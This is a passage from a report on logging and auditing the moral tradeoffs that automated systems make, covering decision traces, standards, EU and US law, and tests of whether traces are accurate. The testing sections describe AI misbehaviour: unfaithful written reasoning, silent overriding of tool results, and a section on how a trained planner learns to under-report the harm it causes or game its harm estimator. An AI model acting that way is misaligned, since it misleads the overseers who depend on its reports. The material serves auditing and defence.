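The ranges show how secure the choice was. If B's utility is really 88 and its ethical cost 6, its score falls to 70, just below D's 71. But the four cost estimates come from one risk model, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. Multiplying every harm by the same factor has the same effect on the choice as multiplying λ by that factor. B wins for any λ up to 5.5, so it would still win if every harm were 1.8 times the model's estimate.

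The list of options is probably the easiest field to manipulate. In the example of the self-driving car that hit a safety fence, the manufacturer could change the verdict on harm by leaving "alert the driver" out of the model. For the same reason, the sample record shows that the planner discarded routes before scoring, one of which might have been harmless and taken 41 minutes.

A record of human approval is ambiguous unless it specifies what the person approved. The fleet manager accepted a rule in advance and never saw this trip, so an entry reading "Approved by: fleet manager" would falsely suggest that the manager supervised it.

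A car that chooses a path many times a second can't write out all these fields each time. But the baseline, rule, weight and versions rarely change, so the system can store them once and refer to them in each decision's record. It could also keep only the Pareto-optimal alternatives, provided it records how many others it dropped. Even a complete record may be wrong about what drove the decision, and checking this takes separate tests.

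### The ethical black box

Large aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and a modern one records more than 1,000 measurements. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, the "ethical black box". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) stresses that this box should record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that applies its ethical rules. An investigator could then find out why the robot made a wrong decision and recommend changes to its ethical rules as well as to mechanical parts such as its brakes.

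In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) developed the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. The rest hold operational data, which can include motor commands, sensor readings, sound clips and camera images. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. They also hope the robot will be able to answer "Why did you just do that?", which would require it to read its own recorder. That conflicts with the one-way flow, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

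The draft's only field for decisions is optional and holds a four-digit code followed by a reason in words. The draft has no standard fields for rejected options, estimated harms or weights. A manufacturer could record these in the custom fields the draft allows, but two manufacturers would probably do it differently, which defeats much of the purpose of a standard.

Two other features would make the draft's recorder a poor archive for moral tradeoffs. It holds a fixed number of records and overwrites the oldest when it is full. With room for 400 records, as in the draft's example, a robot that wrote ten a second would keep each one for only 40 seconds. That may be long enough to cover a collision, but the records would be gone before a complaint arrived the next week. Each record also ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic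 one. It can detect accidental damage but gives little protection against someone who edits a record and recalculates the checksum.

*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) lists IEEE 7001, which an international engineering association published in 2021, among a new generation of explicitly ethical standards. The standard sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. A robot might therefore be transparent to an investigator but not to the person working beside it.

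### Logging standards for AI systems

Two newer standards cover the logging of AI systems in general. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, contains requirements and an information model for logging events. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as designed for use with a risk management system. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is intended to support the EU's AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. Neither was finished then, so a company that designs its logs around these standards may have to revise them.

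The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires developers to identify events that help people analyse hazardous situations, risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and possible substantial modifications of the system. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the standard distinguishes internal changes, such as those in sensor values or performance, from external ones, such as new users or surroundings.

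An event log of this kind could record that a sensor failed at 08:12 and that the vehicle then braked. It might contain nothing about the vehicle choosing B over C, because nothing went wrong. An ethical cost often arises when a system works as its designers intended, so a log of faults and hazards can easily omit it. None of the section headings in the European draft mentions rejected options or weights, though a developer could choose to log each tradeoff as an event.

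### Separate costs in the records of AI agents

Software agents built on language models complete tasks in many steps, such as reading files, calling tools and editing databases. A survey of research on these agents by Liu and Li (2026), *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, proposes a record for each step that keeps different kinds of cost apart. The cost of step $e_i$ is

$$C(e_i)=(r_i,\,m_i,\,\rho_i)$$

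where $r_i$ is the computing resources used, $m_i$ is the money spent and $\rho_i$ is the risk of side effects, such as deleted data. Utility belongs to the task as a whole. Deleting a customer's files may take very little computing and cost almost nothing, so a single total dominated by computing costs would make it look like one of the cheapest things the agent did.

Liu and Li recommend reporting the raw measures before combining them, because a saving in one place may only shift the burden elsewhere. An agent might save a dollar of computing by skipping a check that then takes an employee an hour. They note that existing evaluation methods don't track whether such burdens fall on the people who review an agent's work.

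The proposed record, the TraceCard, labels each step's risk on a scale from "none" to "irreversible". Another label classifies the step as reversible, compensable or irreversible. "Compensable" is close to a moral remainder, because it marks damage that somebody can still make up for. But the card has no field for the person who suffers the damage, and the costs it records are mostly the operator's own.

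Liu and Li's formula calculates the cost of a whole task by adding up the costs of its steps. This works for dollars, but the card uses labels, and two "medium" risks have no definite sum. A designer would have to either assign numbers to the labels, which brings back the problem of measuring harm, or count how many steps received each label.

To find what a step contributed, they suggest replacing it with a neutral alternative, running the rest of the task again and comparing the results:

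$$\Delta U(e_i)=U(\tau)-U(\tau[e_i\rightarrow\varnothing])$$

Here τ is the whole sequence of steps and ∅ is the neutral alternative. This measures usefulness by comparison with a baseline, the same method used to measure counterfactual harm. Liu and Li point out that such replays often fail outside a test environment because the agent has already changed something it can't restore. So the evidence will tend to be weakest for irreversible steps, the ones a reviewer would most want to examine.

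They call an agent's run misaligned if a feasible alternative would have been at least as useful at a lower cost, or more useful at no greater cost. All four routes pass this test because they are Pareto-optimal. The test is useful for finding waste, but a reviewer still needs the weight or limit to understand why the vehicle preferred B.

### From single records to a score for the system

A regulator may want to know whether a fleet behaves well over a month, not whether one trip was justified. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose scoring individual decisions against an ethical standard and then combining the scores. If $a_i$ is the ethical cost of decision $i$ and there are $N$ decisions, the total and average are

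$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i$$

They also define a ratio, the share of decisions that fail the standard.

Suppose two fleets make 1,000 trips each. The first takes route A on 50 trips, at a cost of 12 each, and the second takes route B on 150 trips, at a cost of 4 each. Both use the harmless route C for the rest. Each fleet has a total cost of 600, or an average of 0.6 per trip. If the standard is a cost below 10, the first fleet fails on 5% of trips and the second never fails. If the standard is no harm at all, the second fleet looks worse, because it fails on 15% of trips and the first on 5%. A regulator would need the standard and the spread of costs as well as the ratio.

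The average and the ratio depend on what counts as one decision. A trip on route B might be counted as one choice of route or as 200 choices about steering and speed. Its ethical cost of 4 averages 4 per decision if the trip is one decision, and 0.02 if it is 200. A company could halve its average by logging enough trivial decisions to double the total, without changing how its vehicles drive.

Waters and colleagues recognise this problem. They define a decision as the selection made at a point where more than one action was possible, but they allow many ways of identifying such points. In a neural network, even the activation of a single node could count. They suggest that counting only a system's outputs is probably enough for most ethical questions, and that comparisons between systems are unlikely to mean much unless both count decisions the same way. For vehicles, it would be simpler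 to report harm per trip or per kilometre, which a company can't change by rewriting its log.

Outputs are harder to count when a person acts on them. Officials in the United States use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant or prisoner will reoffend, before a judge decides on bail or a parole board decides on parole. Waters and colleagues treat the tool's score, a human decision made without the tool and a human decision made with it as outputs of different systems. They set the size of the benefit or harm at 1 for a risk score, 5 for a bail decision and 10 for parole. They offer these rough judgements as a sketch because the evidence is so thin. Separating the systems is still useful, because adding the score's harm to that of the final decision could easily count the same wrongful detention twice.

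They also give a decision the symbol ∅, for "unacceptable", instead of a number if it violates rights or its fairness is below 0.8. They estimate fairness at 0.75, give or take 0.25, for all nine combinations of decision-maker and decision. The midpoint would rule out every combination, including people who decide without any tool, but the range extends to 1.0, so all nine could also meet the fairness threshold.

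The cut-off comes from the "four-fifths" rule in American discrimination law, which compares selection rates as a ratio. But part of Waters and colleagues' fairness measure is 1 minus the difference between two groups' false-positive rates. If a tool wrongly labels 5% of one group and 10% of another as dangerous, that part scores 0.95, even though the error is twice as common in the second group.

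A system-level report also can't average a set of scores that includes ∅. It would have to give the number of unacceptable decisions separately, which is probably the right way to report them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring loan applicants or selecting job candidates. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as toys. The delivery vehicle would mostly fall outside these duties, because the Act leaves road vehicles to separate EU rules.

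Six of its articles matter here:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be capable of logging events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- **Article 13** requires instructions that enable the deployer, the organisation using the system, to interpret its output. Where relevant, they must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.
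- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** gives deployers a similar duty to keep logs. They must also assign people to oversee the system and, for many uses, tell the people concerned that it is involved in decisions about them.
- **Article 27** requires an impact assessment on fundamental rights before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems.
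- **Article 86** gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a listed high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a figure for ethical cost. A bank's system could satisfy Article 12 with logs that contain no rejected options and no weights. Article 12 sets detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database.

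Article 27 comes closest to the idea. The deployer has to describe which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. These descriptions match several fields of the sample record. But the deployer assesses a use of the system in advance rather than each decision, and it can describe the harms in words without comparing them with any benefit.

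Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The right to reasons under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. It doesn't require event logs. Article 35 requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

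The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to information on 27 February 2025 in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

The court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that an extra €200 of monthly income would have led to approval.

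The law requires an explanation that is more useful to an applicant than a raw trace. A lender that disclosed only "utility 40, ethical cost 12, λ = 3" would probably not comply, even if all three numbers were correct. A good trace would still help the lender, which needs to know what the system did before it can explain the decision.

But the right belongs only to people whose personal data the system uses. The residents of Mill Lane bear the noise and danger of route B, yet the planner may hold no data about them. Article 86 of the AI Act has a similar limit, since it protects only people who are subject to a decision. The "people affected" field therefore covers people who have no right to an explanation under either law.

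### Assessments and audits in the United States

California comes closer to requiring businesses to set harms beside benefits. Regulations under its consumer privacy law, in force since 1 January 2026, require covered businesses to carry out risk assessments for some uses of personal data, including the use of automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing or jobs. The business must identify the benefits of the processing and its negative effects on consumers. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. From January 2027, consumers can also ask how the technology reached a decision about them.

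A California risk assessment thus describes both sides of the tradeoff, though the business doesn't have to quantify either. It also covers a type of processing rather than a single decision, so it wouldn't show that the system rejected a less harmful option in a particular case.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a numerical measure of bias for certain automated hiring tools. An employer can use one of these tools only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. For tools that select candidates, the auditor divides the selection rate of each sex, race or ethnic group by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

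Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring an ethical figure. It measures one kind of unfairness across many applicants, but not the harm to any individual applicant.

| Rule | Logs | Reasons | Impact assessment or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for using them | General information for deployers | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Yes, for at least six months | No | No |
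| AI Act, Article 27 | No | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | No | Yes | No |
| California's regulations | No | Yes, on request | Yes |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | No | Yes, with a bias ratio |

### Privacy and trade secrets

The fields that make a tradeoff easiest to inspect may also reveal the most about other people. Suppose a patient asks why a hospital gave a kidney to someone else. A complete list of rejected options and reasons would disclose the other patient's age, health and number of dependants. Under the GDPR, a person's right to a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights of others, so the hospital would have to remove or generalise some of these details.

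The GDPR also requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. This is in tension with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, and with recording bystanders in case they later deserve an apology. One compromise is to describe affected people as groups in the main trace and keep names in a separate file with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. That might work for a hospital, but naming the cyclists a vehicle passes would usually mean identifying them from camera images. That intrusion on their privacy could be worse than the harm it was meant to record.

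Companies may refuse to disclose weights or models on the grounds that they are trade secrets. They may also fear that a written tradeoff will become evidence against them. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court held that a trade secret claim doesn't automatically defeat a customer's request. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. California's regulations let a business leave trade secrets out of its answers to consumers.

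Reporting both figures would make it difficult to keep λ secret. Suppose the vehicle's owner discloses that B has a utility of 92 and an ethical cost of 4, and that the vehicle would have taken harmless route C if C's utility had been above 80. Readers who know that the rule is a weighted sum can solve 92 − 4λ = 80 and find that λ is 3. But λ is a judgement about how much harm to others is acceptable, and a company has a much weaker case for hiding that judgement than for hiding its software.

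## Testing whether a decision trace is accurate

A decision trace can have an entry in every field and still be inaccurate. The harm estimate may be wrong, or it may be right but have had no influence on the choice. The trace may also leave out a safer option or a person who got hurt. A trace can pass a test for one of these failures and fail a test for another.

| Failure | Tests |
|---|---|
| The cost estimate is wrong | Compare predicted harms with outcomes; have an independent estimator score the options again |
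| The stated cost did not influence the choice | Change only the harm and see what moves; work out the weight that the choices imply |
| The record omits options or harms | Have somebody else search for them; plant a known one and see whether it appears |

### Comparing predicted harms with outcomes

To check harm estimates, an auditor can group trips with similar predictions and compare the predicted total with the harm that followed. This works well for common harms such as noise, but less well for serious harms, because they are rare. Suppose the planner gives each trip on route B a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a cyclist, and the true chance is 3 in 10,000. Over 10,000 trips, the planner predicts one injury and the true average is three. But there is a 20% chance of one injury or none, so the company could easily conclude that the planner was right. After 100,000 trips the expected numbers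 are 10 and 30, which are hard to confuse, but by then about 30 cyclists have been hurt.

Outcomes also cover only the routes the vehicle took. They don't show what would have happened under the baseline, so they test the forecast of events better than they test the harm figure.

Choosing between estimates creates a further bias. Suppose two equally useful routes each have a true harm of 4, and each route's estimate is independently either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the vehicle takes the route with the lower estimate. The estimate for the chosen route is therefore 2 three times out of four, and its average is 3. An auditor would find that the reported harm was, on average, a quarter too low.

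A faster check is to give a second model the same options without the first model's scores. If it puts B's harm at 5 instead of 4, B still scores highest at λ = 3. If it puts B's harm at 7.5 and agrees about the other routes, B's score falls to 69.5 and D scores highest with 71, so that disagreement needs an explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence because both models may miss the same harms. If each model misses 10% of serious harms and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%, but if they learned from the same accident records, both could miss nearly the same 10%.

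If the estimator is a language model, a reviewer can also ask it for the same quantity in two ways and compare the answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two amounts should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgements. The same check works for harm. If a model scores the harm of A at 12 and of B at 4, it should put the extra harm of A at 8. If it answers 3, at least one of the figures is wrong.

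### Changing only the harm

To find out whether the reported cost influenced the choice, an auditor can rerun a decision with a different harm:

1. Copy a recorded decision, including everything the system had as input.
2. Change one fact that affects harm and nothing else, such as the number of cyclists on Mill Lane.
3. Run the system several times and note the reported cost and the choice.
4. Repeat the test with a change that has no moral relevance.

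The size of the change matters. With λ = 3, B scores 80 and the runner-up, D, scores 71, so the vehicle should keep to B until B's harm passes 7. Raising the harm from 4 to 6 should change the reported cost but not the choice. Raising it to 8 cuts B's score to 68, and the vehicle should switch to D. There are four possible results of a change this large:

| Reported cost | Choice | Likely explanation |
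|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The cost influenced the choice |
| Changes | Stays the same | The system reports the cost but doesn't use it as stated |
| Stays the same | Changes | Something outside the record responds to the harm |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The system doesn't detect the harm |

Changing an irrelevant detail serves as a control. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for changing exactly one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day. If a system's decision changes as often when these details change as when the harm does, the harm probably didn't determine the decision. The detail has to be irrelevant in the case being tested. Rain would be a poor control for a vehicle because it affects braking.

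*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used a similar design. Language models chose between two options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and named the attribute that mattered most. When the options were drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers fitted weights to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested them on 100 others. Across four model families, each in two settings, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices. But the models named the attribute with the largest fitted influence only 61.0% of the time.

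Some of that gap comes from the scoring. When the fitted weights predicted the wrong option, the "most influential" attribute favoured the option the model had rejected, so a model with a sensible reason for its own choice couldn't match it. If the models always gave reasons that favoured their choices, the match rate when the weights predicted the right option was about 76% (61.0/80.4), and roughly one in four stated reasons still disagreed with the fitted one.

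For one model, Freedman and Toni also edited the prompts, either removing an attribute or setting it to "medium" for both options. Equalising safety this way is close to changing only the harm. If the model based its choice on safety, that choice should often change once safety no longer favours either option.

### Reasons in a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company might want to use that text as the trace. But the text may include something that wasn't a reason for the answer, or leave out something that was causally important. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models about both problems in one of its prompts.

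Experiments have found both kinds of gap. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one in which researchers added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers. These features systematically influenced the models, but the models never mentioned them. The paper also describes a test in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the test used only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

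*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether 16 models' written reasoning steps mattered by removing them one at a time. For general-purpose models, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. When judging sentiment, Grok-4 scored lower on this test with its reasoning mode on than with it off, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful. The test can underrate reasoning that contains more than one good argument, because removing one may not change the answer even if the model relied on both.

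A good decision doesn't prove that the stated reasons for it are accurate. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It also found that reasoning was less faithful to the final answer when the model was less certain of it, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. A reviewer with limited time might therefore start with the close decisions. AI developers also report limits to what they can learn by monitoring reasoning traces.

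### Recovering the weight from choices

An auditor can test a stated weight without reading any reasoning. Under a weighted sum, a system that picks option $a$ over option $b$ must have a λ for which

$$U(a)-\lambda C(a)\ge U(b)-\lambda C(b)$$

Picking B from the four routes implies a λ between 1 and 5.5. A log that records λ = 8 contradicts that choice, because the vehicle would have taken C at that weight.

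More decisions narrow the range. Suppose the vehicle later picks a route with a utility of 85 and a harm of 3 over one with a utility of 90 and a harm of 5. The vehicle gives up 5 units of utility to avoid 2 units of harm, so λ is at least 2.5. Together, the two decisions put λ between 2.5 and 5.5.

A contradiction shows that something in the log is wrong, but not which entry. The choice depends on λ multiplied by the harm. If the vehicle really used λ = 8 but its harm estimates were half as large as those in the log, it would pick B, just as it would with λ = 4 and the logged harms. Only a separate check of the harm estimates can show whether the log has the wrong λ or the wrong harms.

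Real systems may also choose inconsistently. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by fitting a model's preferences together with its errors. For the vehicle, a rule of the same type would be

$$P(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\frac{e^{S(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{S(b)/T}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

where $S(a)$ is the score of option $a$, $T$ controls how often close scores lead to different choices, ε is the chance of a lapse in which the system picks at random, and $n$ is the number of options. If λ is 8, $T$ is tiny and ε is 4%, the vehicle will pick B on about 1% of trips. One B in a hundred trips would fit the log. Twenty would be strong evidence against it.

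Some patterns of choice don't reveal a tradeoff. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tried to infer how much models would pay for features such as a view. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option, so its choices revealed nothing about prices. When the researchers told Gemini-3.1-Pro to act as a student, price alone predicted every choice. Shuffling the options exposes the first problem, but there is no similar remedy for the second. Likewise, if a vehicle always takes the least harmful route, its choices give only a lower bound on λ.

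### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known attempt to recover moral weights from a language model's choices is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they preferred and required the answer "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the formula

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

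Here $p$ is the probability that the model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and Φ converts the difference in utility into a probability. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

To compare lives, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Setting two countries' utilities equal gives an exchange rate. If both have $a=1$ and their values of $b$ differ by 2.3, one life from the favoured country is worth about ten from the other, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's exchange rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also note that asking the same model directly may produce a denial of any such preference.

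*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that the forced choice produced the result. It asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another, on a scale with or without a neutral midpoint. The model favoured some countries when the scale had no midpoint, but answered "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries when it had one.

This is good evidence that the format matters, but it doesn't refute the exchange rate. The follow-up compared one life with one life, and a model that is neutral in that comparison might still save one Japanese person over five Americans. The model may also have learned to answer sensitive questions neutrally. But the original prompt is ambiguous too. It doesn't specify that the people in the rejected option will die, so a model could treat it as a question about which piece of news is better.

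Neutral answers are common elsewhere too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their values, and they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A weight fitted to forced choices would hide much of this neutrality.

Even coherent preferences may have little effect on what a model does outside the questionnaire used to measure them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted an average of 94.4% of the models' further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable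 from chance. Simply urging the models to do well raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%.

That experiment tested whether an outcome makes a model write better, not whether it changes a choice of route. Still, an auditor checking a delivery vehicle's λ should test its planner on the kind of decisions the trace describes rather than give it a questionnaire about lives.

### Raising the price of the ethical option

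Another way to measure a weight is to raise the utility of the more harmful option until the system switches to it. In our example, an auditor could raise the utility of route A while leaving its harm at 12. At λ = 3, the vehicle should switch from B to A when A's utility passes 116, because A's score is then 116 − 36 = 80, the same as B's. If it switches at 105, the implied λ is (105 − 92)/(12 − 4), or about 1.6.

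Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tried such a test on simulated agents. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees for a short agent that couldn't reach it. The researchers put a desert between two patches of fruit, so that helping took the tall agent away from its own food, and made the desert wider from one test to the next. They had trained three tall agents with a penalty for getting ahead of their partner:

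$$r'=r-\beta\max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}}-\tilde r_{\text{short}},\,0)$$

Here $r$ is the tall agent's reward from fruit, and each $\tilde r$ is an agent's recent reward. The agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5 as the desert grew. The agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping as soon as the cost rose.

The ranking matches the weights the researchers built in, which suggests the test can detect a difference in weights. But Mao and colleagues drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, because they hadn't run the same test on a morally neutral behaviour. An agent may keep helping no matter what it gives up because it is inflexible. An auditor could check for this by offering the vehicle two harmless routes and raising the utility of the one it doesn't usually take. If the vehicle still keeps to its usual route, its continued choice of B is weak evidence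 that it weighs ethics.

### Finding what the record leaves out

None of these tests will find a route that the planner never listed. To find one, someone has to search again without the planner's filters, such as the 40-minute limit in the sample record. An auditor can also test the planner on a known case, for instance by adding a harmless 35-minute route to a test map and checking whether the planner lists it.

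Two reviewers who search separately for omitted harms can estimate how many they both missed. Suppose one finds 10, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the omitted harms, the total is about 20. Together the reviewers have found 14, so about 6 remain. If they tend to miss the same harms, the true number is higher.

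People can't read every trace, so companies may use automatic detectors to label them. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited such detectors in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time, and collected up to 1,000 traces per model. In one example, the calculator returned 29 when the right answer was 30, and the model carried on with 30 without calling the calculator again. One detector correctly recorded that the error hadn't spread, and another correctly recorded that the model hadn't rechecked the result. Neither recorded that the model had replaced the calculator's answer with its own. Depending on the model, such silent corrections followed between 10% and 85% of the faults whose effect the detectors could determine.

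The label for whether a model had checked a result was especially poor. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 traces (83%), but the reviewer had found no checking in 75 of them, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29. Most errors came from counting any repeated calculation as a check, even when the model was stuck in a loop. Two other people labelled a sample of traces without seeing the detector's labels, and the kappa between them was also 0.29. A field such as "harm estimate verified: yes" should therefore link to the step where the checking happened.

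Adeniji and colleagues also gave models a chemistry task that required looking up values they couldn't recompute. When the lookup returned a wrong value, the models used it in 681 of 702 cases. A planner that gets its harm estimates from a separate risk model may also be unable to recompute them, and would then copy a wrong estimate into the trace.

### Why a system may learn to under-report

Suppose developers train the vehicle to maximise utility minus 3 times the ethical cost, and let the vehicle report that cost itself. Taking route B and reporting a cost of 4 earns 80. Taking route A earns 64 if the vehicle reports the true cost of 12, but 94 if it reports a cost of 2. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so the vehicle will tend to learn to take the harmful route and report a small number, even if it has no intention to deceive.

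Raising the weight λ to make the vehicle more careful also raises the reward for a false report. Leaving out 10 units of harm gains 30 points at λ = 3 and 80 points at λ = 8.

Developers can address under-reporting by using one model to estimate the ethical cost and another to make the decision. The decision-making model then can't improve its score by writing a smaller number. Developers can train the estimator for accuracy, for example by penalising the squared difference between its estimate and the harm that follows. The average penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the expected harm, so under-reporting increases it.

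Even with a separate estimator, the decision-making model can improve its score by finding options whose harm the estimator underrates. If the estimator ignores noise at night, routes past bedroom windows will seem harmless, and training will steer the vehicle towards them. If the decision-making model also writes the descriptions that the estimator scores, it can learn to leave out cyclists, so the estimator needs its own access to maps and sensors. A company that trains both models may also prefer an estimator that reports less harm. Using a separate estimator also doesn't ensure that the harm estimate influences the choice, so it is still useful to vary the harm and check how the vehicle responds.

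Training a system on correct reports of its weights may make its later reports more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options, such as flats, on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each assigned random weights for five features. The researchers estimated the weights the models had learned from their choices, then asked the models to report them. For GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54. After the researchers trained the model on examples of correct reports and tested it on other imaginary people, the correlation rose to 0.74, which means the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from about 29%.

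The researchers could supply correct reports because they had chosen the weights themselves. If a weight emerged in training, developers would first have to estimate it from the system's choices. The models in this experiment also had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, whereas a system that earns more by reporting a low ethical cost would gain from understating it.

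## How people and institutions react to written tradeoffs

An accurate trace is useful only if people make better decisions with it than without it. Health services and safety regulators publish prices for health and life, which has helped outsiders find mistakes in their reasoning. But companies that made similar calculations have faced enormous jury awards, which gives companies a reason not to write them down.

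### A price for a year of healthy life

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality. A year in full health scores 1, death scores 0, and a state that people consider worse than death scores below 0. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether medicines are good value for Britain's National Health Service, uses QALYs to compare new treatments with existing ones. NICE (2026) announced in April that its standard threshold had risen from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained.

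Suppose patients on the existing treatment live for four years at a quality of 0.5, which is 2 QALYs, and the treatment costs £10,000. A new medicine gives them five years at 0.6, or 3 QALYs, for £42,000, so it adds one QALY for an extra £32,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine counts as good value if its cost per extra QALY is below NICE's range, and is not cost-effective if it is above. Within the range, the committee also considers matters such as uncertainty and innovation. This medicine would have been too expensive under the old range but has a chance under the new one. NICE expects the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses a year, on top of about 70.

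The threshold does the same job as the weight λ, and because it is public, people can argue about it and ask why it changed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), a health minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the government had agreed to the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States. NICE defends the government's role by arguing that elected politicians should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. That is reasonable, but nobody could tell from the £35,000 figure that trade policy had influenced it.

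The calculation also omits the patients who would have benefited if the money had been spent on other care. Unless the budget grows, the £32,000 is no longer available for nurses or operations.

Another objection concerns disability. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that most sighted people would give a low score to a year of blindness, which implies that blind people's lives are worth less. If the score were 0.7, ten extra years would count as 10 QALYs for a sighted patient but only 7 for a blind one. NICE can pay more than its standard price where there are significant health inequalities, and for ultra-rare diseases it uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000.

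### A price for a small reduction in risk

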